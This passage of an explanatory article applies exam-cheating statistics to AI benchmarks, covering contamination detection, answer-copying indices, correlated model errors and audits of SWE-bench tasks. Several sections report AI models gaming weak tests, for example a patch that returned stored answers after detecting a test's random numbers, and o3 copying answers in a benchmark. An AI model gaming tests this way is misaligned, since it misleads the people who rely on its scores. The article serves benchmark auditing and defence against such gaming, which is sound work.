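Both the comparison of abilities and the gated model need a list of leaked items, and mistakes in that list quickly weaken the evidence. Suppose the candidate who got 27 of 30 suspect items right still answers 90% of leaked items and 40% of secure ones correctly, but the agency's list contains mistakes.

| What the agency's list contains | Suspect items correct | "Secure" items correct | z |
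|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 suspect items leaked | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 4.1 |
| Only 20 of the 30 suspect items leaked | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 2.6 |
| Only 20 leaked, and 10 "secure" items leaked too | 22 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the candidate cheated on as many items as in the first but falls below the 5% cutoff. Mistakes in the list are hard to avoid, since different groups of candidates may have seen different items. In a simulation described in *Test Security*, a collection of research from the US Law School Admission Council (LSAC), such mistakes worsened the performance of all eight statistics compared.

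The agency also can't safely build its list from the items on which a suspect did unusually well. Selecting items this way would create a large gap in the comparison even for an honest candidate.

Chen and colleagues' model avoids the need for a list by estimating which people cheated and which items leaked at the same time. For right and wrong answers, it is a Rasch model with one extra term:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b + ξηδ

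Here ξ is 1 for a person with preknowledge and 0 for anyone else, η is 1 for a leaked item and 0 for any other, and δ is the advantage from preknowledge. The extra term applies only when ξ and η are both 1. Fitting the model therefore means searching for a group of people who all do better than expected on the same group of items.

This method relies on the strong assumptions that everyone with preknowledge has seen all the leaked items and that nothing else produces the same pattern. But candidates who took the same preparatory course could also do unusually well on the same items. Chen and colleagues recommend treating the results as an initial screening and verifying them with other evidence.

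Wrong answers can also help when an agency doesn't know which questions leaked. Gorney, Wollack and colleagues (2023) search jointly for leaked questions and the people who saw them in advance, using the wrong options people chose as well as their scores. For example, if a leaked answer key contains mistakes, people who memorised it will tend to give the same wrong answers.

In *Advancing test security*, Cao (2025) developed another model that needs no list and combines answers with response times. In simulations, it worked reliably when 40% of the items had leaked, 20% of candidates had preknowledge and the effect on their responses was large. It performed less well on real data. Cao suggests that real candidates behave in more complicated ways and may cheat by other means.

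### Results from a real licensing exam

Several of these methods have a common test case, a computer-based licensing exam whose data the contributors to Cizek and Wollack's 2017 handbook on cheating detection analysed. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, 1,624 candidates answered 170 items. The testing programme had flagged 41 of the candidates as likely cheaters and believed that 64 of the items had leaked. (Sinharay describes a dataset from the same handbook with 1,644 candidates and 61 leaked items, presumably another form of the exam.)

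The programme reached these judgments by analysing the data and then investigating, which brought in other information. The 41 are not proven cheaters, and the programme may have missed others. *A Short Note on Aberrant Responses Bias in Item Response Theory*, which uses the same data, calls them "possible cheaters". Using these labels to judge a statistical method is also somewhat circular, because statistical analysis helped to produce them. An experiment can avoid this problem. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* reports a field study in which the researchers induced cheating, so they knew who had cheated.

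Chen and colleagues did not give their model the programme's labels. They used them afterwards to check its results, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for chance:

| Information used | AUC for people | AUC for items |
|---|---|---|
| Number or share of correct answers | 0.552 | 0.524 |
| Average log response time | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Two-way model, answers only | 0.868 | 0.836 |
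| Two-way model, answers and times | 0.892 | 0.867 |

The model did far better than the simple measures and didn't need a list of leaked items. Using only the answers, it estimated that 2.8% of candidates had cheated and 40% of items had leaked, close to the programme's figures of 2.5% and 38%.

An AUC measures how well a method ranks people, not how many cheaters it catches. To decide whom to flag, Chen and colleagues set a limit on the expected share of innocent people among those flagged. Using only answers, the model flagged 25 people at a limit of 1%, 46 at 5% and 61 at 10%. They don't report how many of the 41 people on the programme's list were in each group. But at the 1% limit, the model must have missed at least 16 of the 41. At the 10% limit, at least 20 of the 61 flagged people (33%) were not on the list. Either the programme missed many cheaters or the model underestimated the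 share of innocent people among those it flagged.

For items, Chen and colleagues instead limited the expected share of leaked items among those the model cleared, because leaving a leaked item in a high-stakes test can be worse than replacing a good one. To keep that share below 1%, the model flagged 100 of the 170 items, so an agency that followed this rule would have to replace more than half of its exam. The programme considered at least 36 of the flagged items secure.

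The response times also suggest that the people the model identifies as cheaters differ from those labeled as cheaters. If a typical cheater answered leaked items 46% faster, the average difference between the 64 leaked items and the 106 others would be more than four standard errors. Response times alone should then separate cheaters from honest candidates almost perfectly, but adding them raised the AUC only from 0.868 to 0.892. Some of the 41 may have gained much less from preknowledge than the model's typical cheater, or may not have cheated.

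Agencies may have better methods than these. Hao and Fauss (2024) work at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams. They write in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* that testing companies don't publish many of their methods because the research is sensitive.

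## Can these methods find leaked or exploitable items in AI benchmarks?

An AI evaluator can often close a leak and rerun the same model on the same tasks. This is close to making a candidate forget a leaked question and answer it again, which a testing agency can't do. The *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* project closed leaks by blocking code-hosting websites and hiding test material. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes.

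Even if the leak made no difference, some results would change because models don't perform identically every time, but those changes should be about equally common in both directions. With 201 changes, the difference between the two directions would have a standard deviation of √201, or about 14. The actual difference was 171, or about 12 standard deviations. Because each task is compared with itself, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate ability or difficulty. As with Cursor's sealed harness, though, part of the drop may come from blocking honest uses of the web.

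This approach works only for leaks that an evaluator can close. Evaluators can't easily remove an answer from a model's memory, and they can't fix a loophole in a task's tests before finding it.

### Tasks that accept wrong answers

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such loopholes in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect fixes that would pass each task's tests. It could see the problem description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, which the prompt labelled as the answer to avoid. It wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed the tests, across 14 of the 49 tasks.

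A passing patch may be correct, though, even if its author meant it to be wrong. Rajan compared each passing patch with the real fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing "exploits" were the real fix. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, counted these three and reported that 28.6% of the 49 tasks were hackable. The corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4%. One of the genuine exploits set the required security options only for the file names that appear in the test.

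The exploit rate depends heavily on the attacker. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, or about 58%. Without the excerpt from the real fix, it averaged 32%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real fix. When a bug is small, the shortest passing patch may well be the right one, and the model may also have memorised some of the fixes.

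"Hackable" is also a broad label here. A task counts as hackable if some passing patch behaves differently from the real fix on at least one input, even if the difference is harmless. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that differed from the real fix on an input mentioned in the problem description for only 22% of tasks.

#### Do models pass these tasks more often?

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan checked this with 134 public SWE-bench submissions, grouping tasks by how difficult people had rated them. The last two columns give the share of random sets of tasks that produced a gap at least as large as the observed one.

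| Tasks flagged as hackable | Gap in pass rate (points) | Submissions with a positive gap | Random sets, same difficulty | Random sets, same difficulty and equally passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, unchecked (14 tasks) | 14.1 | 123 of 134 | 8% | not given |
| Sonnet 4, checked (11) | 7.6 | 109 of 134 | 25% | 50% |
| Sonnet 5.5, checked, one run (28) | 28.6 | 130 of 134 | under 0.1% | 9% |
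| Sonnet 5.5, hackable in at least two of three runs (29) | 30.9 | 129 of 134 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The 14.1-point gap, which the June version also reported, appeared in 123 of the 134 submissions. That agreement is weak evidence because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so if a few flagged tasks happened to be easy, almost every submission would show a gap. Random sets of tasks matched the gap 8% of the time, and removing the three false exploits cut it by almost half.

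Sonnet 5.5's flags give a much larger gap, which is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the gap seems to arise because the flagged tasks are easier to pass at all. Rajan calls a task passable if Sonnet 5.5 wrote any patch that passed, right or wrong. Flagging all 32 passable tasks produces a gap of 27.1 points, nearly as large as the gap for the 28 hackable ones. Pooling three runs leaves some evidence that weak tests have an additional effect, but 35 of the 39 tasks that were passable in any run were also hackable, which leaves only four for comparison.

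Even that additional effect would not show that models gamed the tests. Suppose a fix should work for every file name, but the test checks only one. A model that writes that name into its program gets a 1 in the response matrix, and so does a model that attempted a general fix but overlooked a case. Somebody has to examine the patches to tell them apart.

#### What the passing patches contain

Rajan examined patches from a public dataset whose creators had kept solutions that passed their tests and used them to train a coding agent. Of the 873 patches that Rajan could check, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the real fix on an input that the problem description covers. A Claude model then reviewed the differences, without any human labelling, and judged 60 patches to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 to be harmless and 18 to be unclear.

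The wrong patches include clear cases of gaming. One skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. A third patch loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which could be a shortcut or a mistake. The 6.9% therefore measures how often weak tests passed a wrong fix, and the share of deliberate exploits could be much lower.

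Wrong passes may be rarer on public leaderboards, but estimates vary widely. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks but confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passes from five leading models (0.9%). A separate audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models, runs and standards of proof. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it violated a stated requirement when run and three AI reviews agreed, so 0.9% is better read as a minimum.

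Repairing the tests is harder than finding the weak ones. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the original 731. They mostly dealt with unclear instructions and faulty grading. The engineers did not write new tests, so the team usually removed a task if its tests were too weak. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found exploits for 23. One of these tasks called for a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried.

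Asking an AI model to write better tests can create new faults. In Rajan's first attempt, 62% of the generated tests rejected the real fix. In the run that did not check new tests against the real fix, an AI judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later required every new test to accept the real fix and reject the exploit when run, and obtained working tests for all 23 hacked tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

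### Tasks that reject correct answers

Tests can also fail correct work, which was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

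The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of the benchmark, which is enough to matter when leading models differ by a few points.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which the faulty tasks helped to reveal. A model working only from the description is unlikely to meet a requirement that the description omits, so a pass suggests that the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In effect, these tasks were an unintended version of ImpossibleBench, except that the likely explanation for a pass was recall rather than tampering. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but Dan and colleagues note that by July OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

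#### Faulty items in a response matrix

Expert review is expensive, and the response matrix can help reviewers choose which items to check. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes how to do this with three statistics, using existing results from a public leaderboard. On a sound test of one ability, models that pass one item should be at least as likely as other models to pass any other item. A negative correlation between items, or between an item and the total score, is therefore a reason to inspect the item. The third statistic, the scalability coefficient, also measures how consistent models' results are across items.

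The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, the experts confirmed 84% of these items as faulty. The faults were ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and graders that rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$4.00" when the key was "4". Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after revision.

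The same statistics are poorly suited to finding leaks, which tend to make correlations too high, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations. An analyst looking for negative correlations would therefore miss leaked items. Exploitable tasks could look even better if stronger models find the exploit and weaker ones don't, because the task would then separate strong models from weak ones, as a good item should.

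Item statistics also need some models to fail. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system failed only four of 642 tasks. A matrix of results from such systems would be almost all 1s, whatever the reason for the passes.

### Comparisons that can reveal contamination

Most contamination tests compare how a model behaves on published items with how it behaves on material it should not have seen. Several of the best-known tests date from 2024.

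| Test | What it compares | Sign of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh parallel items (as in ConStat) | Scores on the published benchmark and on a matched one, relative to other models | The model does unexpectedly well on the published benchmark |
| Item order | The published order and random shuffles | The model gives the published order a higher probability |
| Paired rephrasings (PaCoST) | Each item and a reworded version | The model is more confident on the original |
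| Watermarked benchmark | The publisher's hidden pattern of word choices and other patterns | The model favours the publisher's pattern |
| LLM Dataset Inference | Suspect items and unseen items of the same kind | The model predicts the suspect text better |
| CoDeC | An item alone and after another item from the benchmark | Adding the other item lowers the model's confidence |

Fresh parallel items are the closest equivalent of an agency's secure questions. They measure how much a score has been inflated, which is what most evaluators want to know, but new items of equal difficulty are hard to write. Rephrasing avoids that problem because it compares each item with a reworded version of itself. The reworded version must keep the same meaning and read just as naturally, or the model may be less confident for reasons unrelated to memory.

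The order test relies on most benchmarks listing their items in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should assign that order a higher probability than a random shuffle only by chance. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. But the test can miss a model that learned every item from separate web pages without learning their order. A watermark can give stronger evidence if the publisher added it before releasing the benchmark.

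#### How well the tests work now

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three detection methods on 25 open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) matched what was known about the models' training data.

One task used four collections of text, each with a part that the Pythia models had trained on and a part held back from training. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC labelled everything as contaminated, so it was right in only 16. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which compares real text with endings written by another model, was right in 12. The other model had only 2,000 passages to learn from, which was too few for it to write convincing endings, and most benchmarks are no larger than that.

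The good result for LLM Dataset Inference depended on comparing the suspect text with unseen text of the same kind. If the two differ in topic or style, that difference can be mistaken for memorization. An agency would make the same mistake if it compared easy leaked questions with hard secure ones. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that developers' records of their training data are still a more reliable basis for trusting a benchmark.

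Another approach is to search for the items themselves, as Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) did in *BenchMarker*. They searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models tended to be more accurate on the questions that appeared online. This resembles a comparison of leaked and secure items, but widely copied questions may also be easier. The automated search agreed with human searchers on 71% of a validation sample. It was usually right when it reported a match (86% precision) but missed many that people found, so the questions it classed as secure probably included leaked ones.

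### What a negative result rules out

When a test finds no contamination, the benchmark may be clean or the test may have been too weak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) works out how to tell these cases apart.

Suppose a detector gives every item a score, such as how well the model predicts its text. Scores for unseen items follow a distribution P₀, and scores for items seen in training follow P₁. If a fraction α of the benchmark leaked, the scores come from the mixture

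Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

How useful the detector is depends on how far apart the two kinds of items are. Shihab and colleagues call this its efficacy:

e = |mean of P₁ − mean of P₀| / standard deviation of P₀

Contamination moves the average score by αe standard deviations. An average over m items has a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is αe√m standard errors. To catch contamination 80% of the time while flagging 5% of clean benchmarks, the shift has to be about 2.486. The number of items needed is therefore

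m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

Halving the leaked fraction quadruples the number of items needed, as does halving the efficacy.

One of the cases in the paper is a benchmark of 500 items and a detector with an efficacy of 0.5. The smallest fraction it can reliably detect is 2.486 / (0.5 × √500), or 22%. The same formula gives the chance of detecting smaller and larger leaks:

| Leaked items | Shift (standard errors) | Chance of detection |
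|---|---|---|
| 25 of 500 (5%) | 0.6 | 14% |
| 50 of 500 (10%) | 1.1 | 30% |
| 111 of 500 (22%) | 2.5 | 80% |
| 200 of 500 (40%) | 4.5 | Over 99% |

For a 500-item benchmark, a negative result would be strong evidence against a 40% leak, but the audit would miss a 10% leak about 70% of the time. Detecting a 10% leak reliably would take about 2,500 items, and detecting a 5% leak would take almost 10,000. With an efficacy of 0.1, the auditor could not reliably detect contamination even if all 500 items had leaked.

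These figures are for an auditor who knows the average score for unseen items exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from 250 clean items, the smallest reliably detectable leak rises from 22% to 39%.

#### How realistic the numbers are

To see what efficacy a leak might produce, Shihab and colleagues continued training a model on text that included four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. They compared it with a model that had the same training without the questions. Exact copies moved the scores by about 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.7 and questions with shuffled words by 0.4. When the text contained only the answers, they found no effect. The assumed efficacy of 0.5 is plausible for an inexact copy, but some leaks may have no effect that these detectors can measure. The model had just 160 million parameters, so the values for a modern model could be very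 different.

Their experiments also showed that the formula can give sample sizes that are too small. For nine valid tests, it gave sizes of 14 to 72 items, which should have provided an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance was between 1% and 74%. The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Simulating the actual test gave better sample sizes, with detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of the nine cases, but gave no sample size in the other. The approximation should be better at 500 items, but the 22% is still only a rough guide.

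In other experiments, Shihab and colleagues drew the seen and unseen passages from different sources. A classifier that used only the text, and nothing from the model, could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising the source. The researchers fixed this by splitting one source at random and training the model on half.

An outside auditor usually can't measure a method's efficacy, because doing so requires items known to be in the model's training data and matched items known not to be. Companies rarely publish that information for their leading models. An auditor can still assume an efficacy and calculate what a negative result would rule out, but can't check the assumption.

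These limits don't apply to very distinctive evidence. The formula applies when seen and unseen items produce overlapping scores, so that the auditor has to average over many items. When Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a fix from only a task's identification number, that one item was enough to show a leak, though not how much of the benchmark had leaked.

### What could replace response time?

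Testing agencies also look for answers that are correct and suspiciously fast. A model's response time depends partly on the computers that run it, so the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it writes or tool calls it makes might be a better measure. These counts could work because, in Thaman's benchmark, o3 copied answers with far fewer tool calls than the honest method takes.

But short successful runs are normal. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses each and found that the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Gaming may also make a run longer. When a model cheats after getting stuck, as Gui observed, its run includes the tokens from both the failed attempt and the exploit, so a rule that flagged short successes would miss such a run.

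Token use also depends on the harness. Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, although its success rates were within two points. An analyst would have to compare runs from the same harness and adjust for task length and the model's usual wordiness, much as van der Linden's model does with people's answer times.

Dan and colleagues' data relate token counts to success but don't show whether unusually short successes involved cheating. To validate a cutoff, researchers would need runs in which they already know whether the model cheated. Roth and colleagues' games could supply these runs because they record every use of a planted exploit. Researchers could then measure how many gamed runs a cutoff catches and how many honest ones it flags, separately for models that cheat at once and models that cheat after getting stuck.

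## Can answer-copying statistics tell copying from shared mistakes?

The checks described so far examine one test-taker or one item at a time. Copying involves two test-takers, so analysts look for it by comparing their answers. When tests were on paper, agencies had only the final answers, and Hao and Fauss write that the agencies typically looked for similar sequences of answers. An answer-copying index compares how often two test-takers' answers match with how often they would match by chance.

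Matching wrong answers are much stronger evidence of copying than matching right ones, so it matters whether Bo and Dee, who missed the same three questions in the example at the start, also chose the same wrong options. Suppose a candidate working alone would choose the right option on some question with probability 0.8 and one particular wrong option with probability 0.05. A candidate who copies is certain to match. A match on the right option is therefore 1.25 times as likely with copying as without it, while a match on that wrong option is 20 times as likely. Three such matches on right answers nearly double the odds of copying, but three on wrong answers multiply them by 8,000.

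### Three ways to calculate the chance of a match

The K-index, which Holland described in 1996, uses only matching wrong answers. The analyst takes the questions that the suspected source got wrong and finds how often other candidates with as many wrong answers as the suspect made the same mistakes. Suppose the source missed 20 questions and these candidates matched 5 of the 20 wrong answers on average. The chance of a match on any one question is then 5/20, or 0.25. If the suspect matched 12, the binomial probability of 12 or more matches is about 1 in 1,000.

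This method needs no IRT model, but it treats every wrong answer as equally easy to match. It also has little evidence to use when the source is a strong student. If the source missed only three questions and the suspect made the same three mistakes, the calculated probability of a chance match is 0.25³, or 1 in 64, however many right answers the suspect copied.

Wollack's omega (1997) counts all matches, right and wrong. It relies on the nominal response model, which extends IRT from right and wrong answers to the individual options. The probability that a person of ability θ chooses option v is

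P(v) = exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / Σ exp(ξₕ + λₕθ)

where the sum covers all the options h. The constant ξ makes an option more or less popular overall, and λ determines how its popularity changes with ability. The analyst treats the source's answers as fixed and uses the model to find πᵢ, the probability that the suspect would independently choose the source's option on question i. If M is the number of matches,

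ω = (M − Σπᵢ) / √Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

Suppose a test has 50 questions and π is 0.4 on each. The expected number of matches is 20 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5. If the two candidates match on 34 questions, omega is 14/3.5, or about 4. On a normal curve, an honest pair would reach that value about once in 38,000 cases.

The normal curve is only an approximation. The generalized binomial test, which van der Linden and Sotaridona published in 2006, calculates the distribution exactly by adding one question at a time:

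fₙ(x) = πₙ fₙ₋₁(x − 1) + (1 − πₙ) fₙ₋₁(x)

Here fₙ(x) is the probability of x matches in the first n questions. In the example, the exact probability of 34 or more matches is about 1 in 17,000, so the normal curve made the evidence look twice as strong as it was. When matches are much more likely than not, the normal curve makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

The generalized binomial test usually treats both people's answers as uncertain. Suppose the suspected copier and the source would each choose a question's four options with probabilities 0.55, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The chance that they choose the same one is 0.55² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1², or 0.375, whichever option the source chose. Omega takes the source's answer as given, so the chance of a match is 0.55 if the source chose the most popular option and 0.1 if the source chose the least popular.

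| Index | Matches counted | What the analyst treats as fixed | Source of the match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-index | Wrong answers only | The source's wrong answers and the suspect's number of wrong answers | Candidates with as many wrong answers as the suspect |
| Omega | All answers | The source's answers and the suspect's ability | Nominal response model |
| Generalized binomial test | All answers | Both candidates' abilities | A response model for both candidates |

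Omega treats one person as the source, so it can suggest that Bo copied from Dee without suggesting the reverse. The symmetric test suits cases where two people may have worked together.

### Error rates and power

Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) proved in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* that counting matching answers is the most powerful way to detect copying if the analyst knows the true match probabilities. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so they tested several indices on 12 national school exams in Colombia. They drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat each exam in different rooms, so could not have copied from each other. Each index was supposed to flag 1 in 1,000 of these honest pairs.

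| Version | Honest pairs flagged per 1,000, across the 12 exams |
|---|---|
| Omega, with the normal curve | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Omega, with the exact distribution | 1.28 to 1.61 |
| Source's answers not fixed, exact distribution (close to the generalized binomial test) | 0.42 to 1.22 |

The exact version of omega flagged too many honest pairs on every exam because its calculation, though exact, relies on estimated match probabilities. To measure power, Romero and colleagues replaced some of one pupil's answers with another pupil's. Among the indices that stayed near the intended error rate, omega with the normal curve detected the most copying, regardless of how many answers were copied.

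How much an index can catch depends heavily on that number. In the 50-question example, a cutoff of 32 matches would flag about 1 honest pair in 2,000. If a candidate copies some questions at random and has a 0.4 chance of matching on each of the others, the chance of detection is:

| Questions copied, out of 50 | Chance of at least 32 matches |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 15 | 19% |
| 20 | 57% |
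| 25 | 93% |

Someone who copies five answers is almost certain to escape, and even 15 copied answers usually go undetected.

The false-positive rates also may not apply to pupils in the same room, who may make the same mistakes because the same person taught them. Pupils in different rooms mostly had different teachers. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that candidates with very similar educations will probably give similar answers. They found fewer suspicious pairs where supervision was stricter, and in a session where neighbouring pupils worked on different subjects, which suggests that the index detected some real copying. But the schools in these comparisons may have differed in other ways.

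### Models that make the same mistakes

Like classmates who had the same lessons, two language models can give the same wrong answer without either having seen the other's. This can happen because developers train models on overlapping text and sometimes on other models' outputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using existing answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average agreement was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

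These baselines exaggerate the problem for an index like omega, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last, two independent models that both miss it will agree 54% of the time. The nominal response model, which omega uses, allows for these differences, and they can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong on its benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was especially attractive.

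Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline. For each pair of models, they estimated from 36 other models how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide. To predict which pairs would share more mistakes than this, they used file compression to measure how much structure two models' responses to unrelated open-ended prompts had in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. An analyst could use this measure to set the expected number of matches for each pair, but the adjustment would be rough because the average partial correlation was only −0.22.

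#### The trend with capability

Shared mistakes are more common among stronger models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of questions both got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer was about 13 percentage points higher. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and sharing a base architecture added another 8.

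Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, which they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model had its actual accuracy and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right half the time on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 9, or 0.28. If they actually agree 45% of the time, κ is 0.24.

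Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and on one of them it rose in all 14 subjects. Question difficulty did not explain the trend. Instruction tuning made it steeper. κ between the untuned versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04, and between the tuned versions it was 0.17. Developers may use similar data for instruction tuning.

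Wrong answer keys may also contribute to the count of shared mistakes. As models improve, errors in the key account for a growing share of the questions they "miss". Two strong models that both give the true answer to such a question count as sharing a mistake.

The models in both studies are now old, but later work still finds heavily correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave 15 open models true and false claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation between two models'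 errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but pairs from different families still accepted 8.9% of the false claims together, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of classifier, they accepted slightly more.

#### What this does to an index

Suppose an analyst expects two models to match on each of 50 questions with probability 0.4, but shared training makes the true probability 0.6. The expected number of matches is then 30, and the 34 matches that gave an omega of 4 are only 1.2 standard deviations above it. The cutoff of 32 matches, which should flag 1 honest pair in 2,000, would flag about a third of honest pairs.

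Longer tests make this worse. On a school exam, a match probability that is wrong by two percentage points changes omega by about 0.3. On the 14,042 questions in Kim and colleagues' HELM data, the same error would give a pair that hadn't copied an omega of almost 5. An AI evaluator therefore can't rely on a theoretical cutoff and would have to compare each pair with many similar pairs. And because errors are most correlated among the most accurate models, a cutoff based on weaker models would wrongly flag stronger ones as copying.

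Some pairs stand out even by this standard. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Independent training is a very unlikely explanation for such a match, but the answers alone can't show how the models are connected.

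### Copying, inheriting and using the answer key

A model's answers can match another model's because it copied them during the test, for example from leftover files, or because it learned from the other model's outputs in training, which is called distillation. The wrong answers could be identical in both cases. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by rerunning the model without access to the other's answers. The shared mistakes should mostly disappear if the model copied them and remain if it learned them in training.

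A student model that inherits its teacher's errors doesn't necessarily cheat, since it can acquire the teacher's real skills along with them. Evidence of inheritance is strongest when the teacher's developer prepared to test for it, for example by watermarking the teacher's output. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained student models on text from watermarked teachers. A watermark detector flagged 79% to 81% of these students' texts, but only 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark.

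Without a watermark, an investigator has to rely on general resemblance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) proposes a way to identify a student model's teacher from both models' current writing. But *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) cautions that output similarity is not always a reliable way to judge whether two models are independent. The response fingerprints described earlier have a related limit, since they can identify which model is answering but not how it got its answers.

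These indices cannot detect copying from the answer key. The K-index counts matching wrong answers, and the key contains none apart from its own errors. If an analyst treats the key as the source for omega, the number of matches is the test-taker's score. Under the Rasch model, the usual ability estimate makes the expected score equal the actual score, so omega is zero however many answers came from the key.

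### Similarity to the reference solution

Programming tasks offer more information about copying than multiple-choice questions because a correct program can take many forms. An evaluator can compare a model's solution with the reference solution, which is usually the change the project's developers made.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, did this for repairs to security flaws in C and C++ programs. Their similarity score, DiffBLEU, runs from 0 to 1. It gives 60% of the weight to the edits themselves, ignoring comments and the exact text of messages, and 40% to the structure and flow of data in the surrounding code. They called a repair memorised if it scored above 0.75. These are the shares of repairs above that threshold:

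| Model | Model alone, SEC-bench (%) | With agent software, SEC-bench (%) | With agent software, PatchBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7 | 27.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0 | 24.3 | 0.9 |

SEC-bench uses 300 publicly known flaws. For PatchBench, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the code around them, so that the original repair would no longer work.

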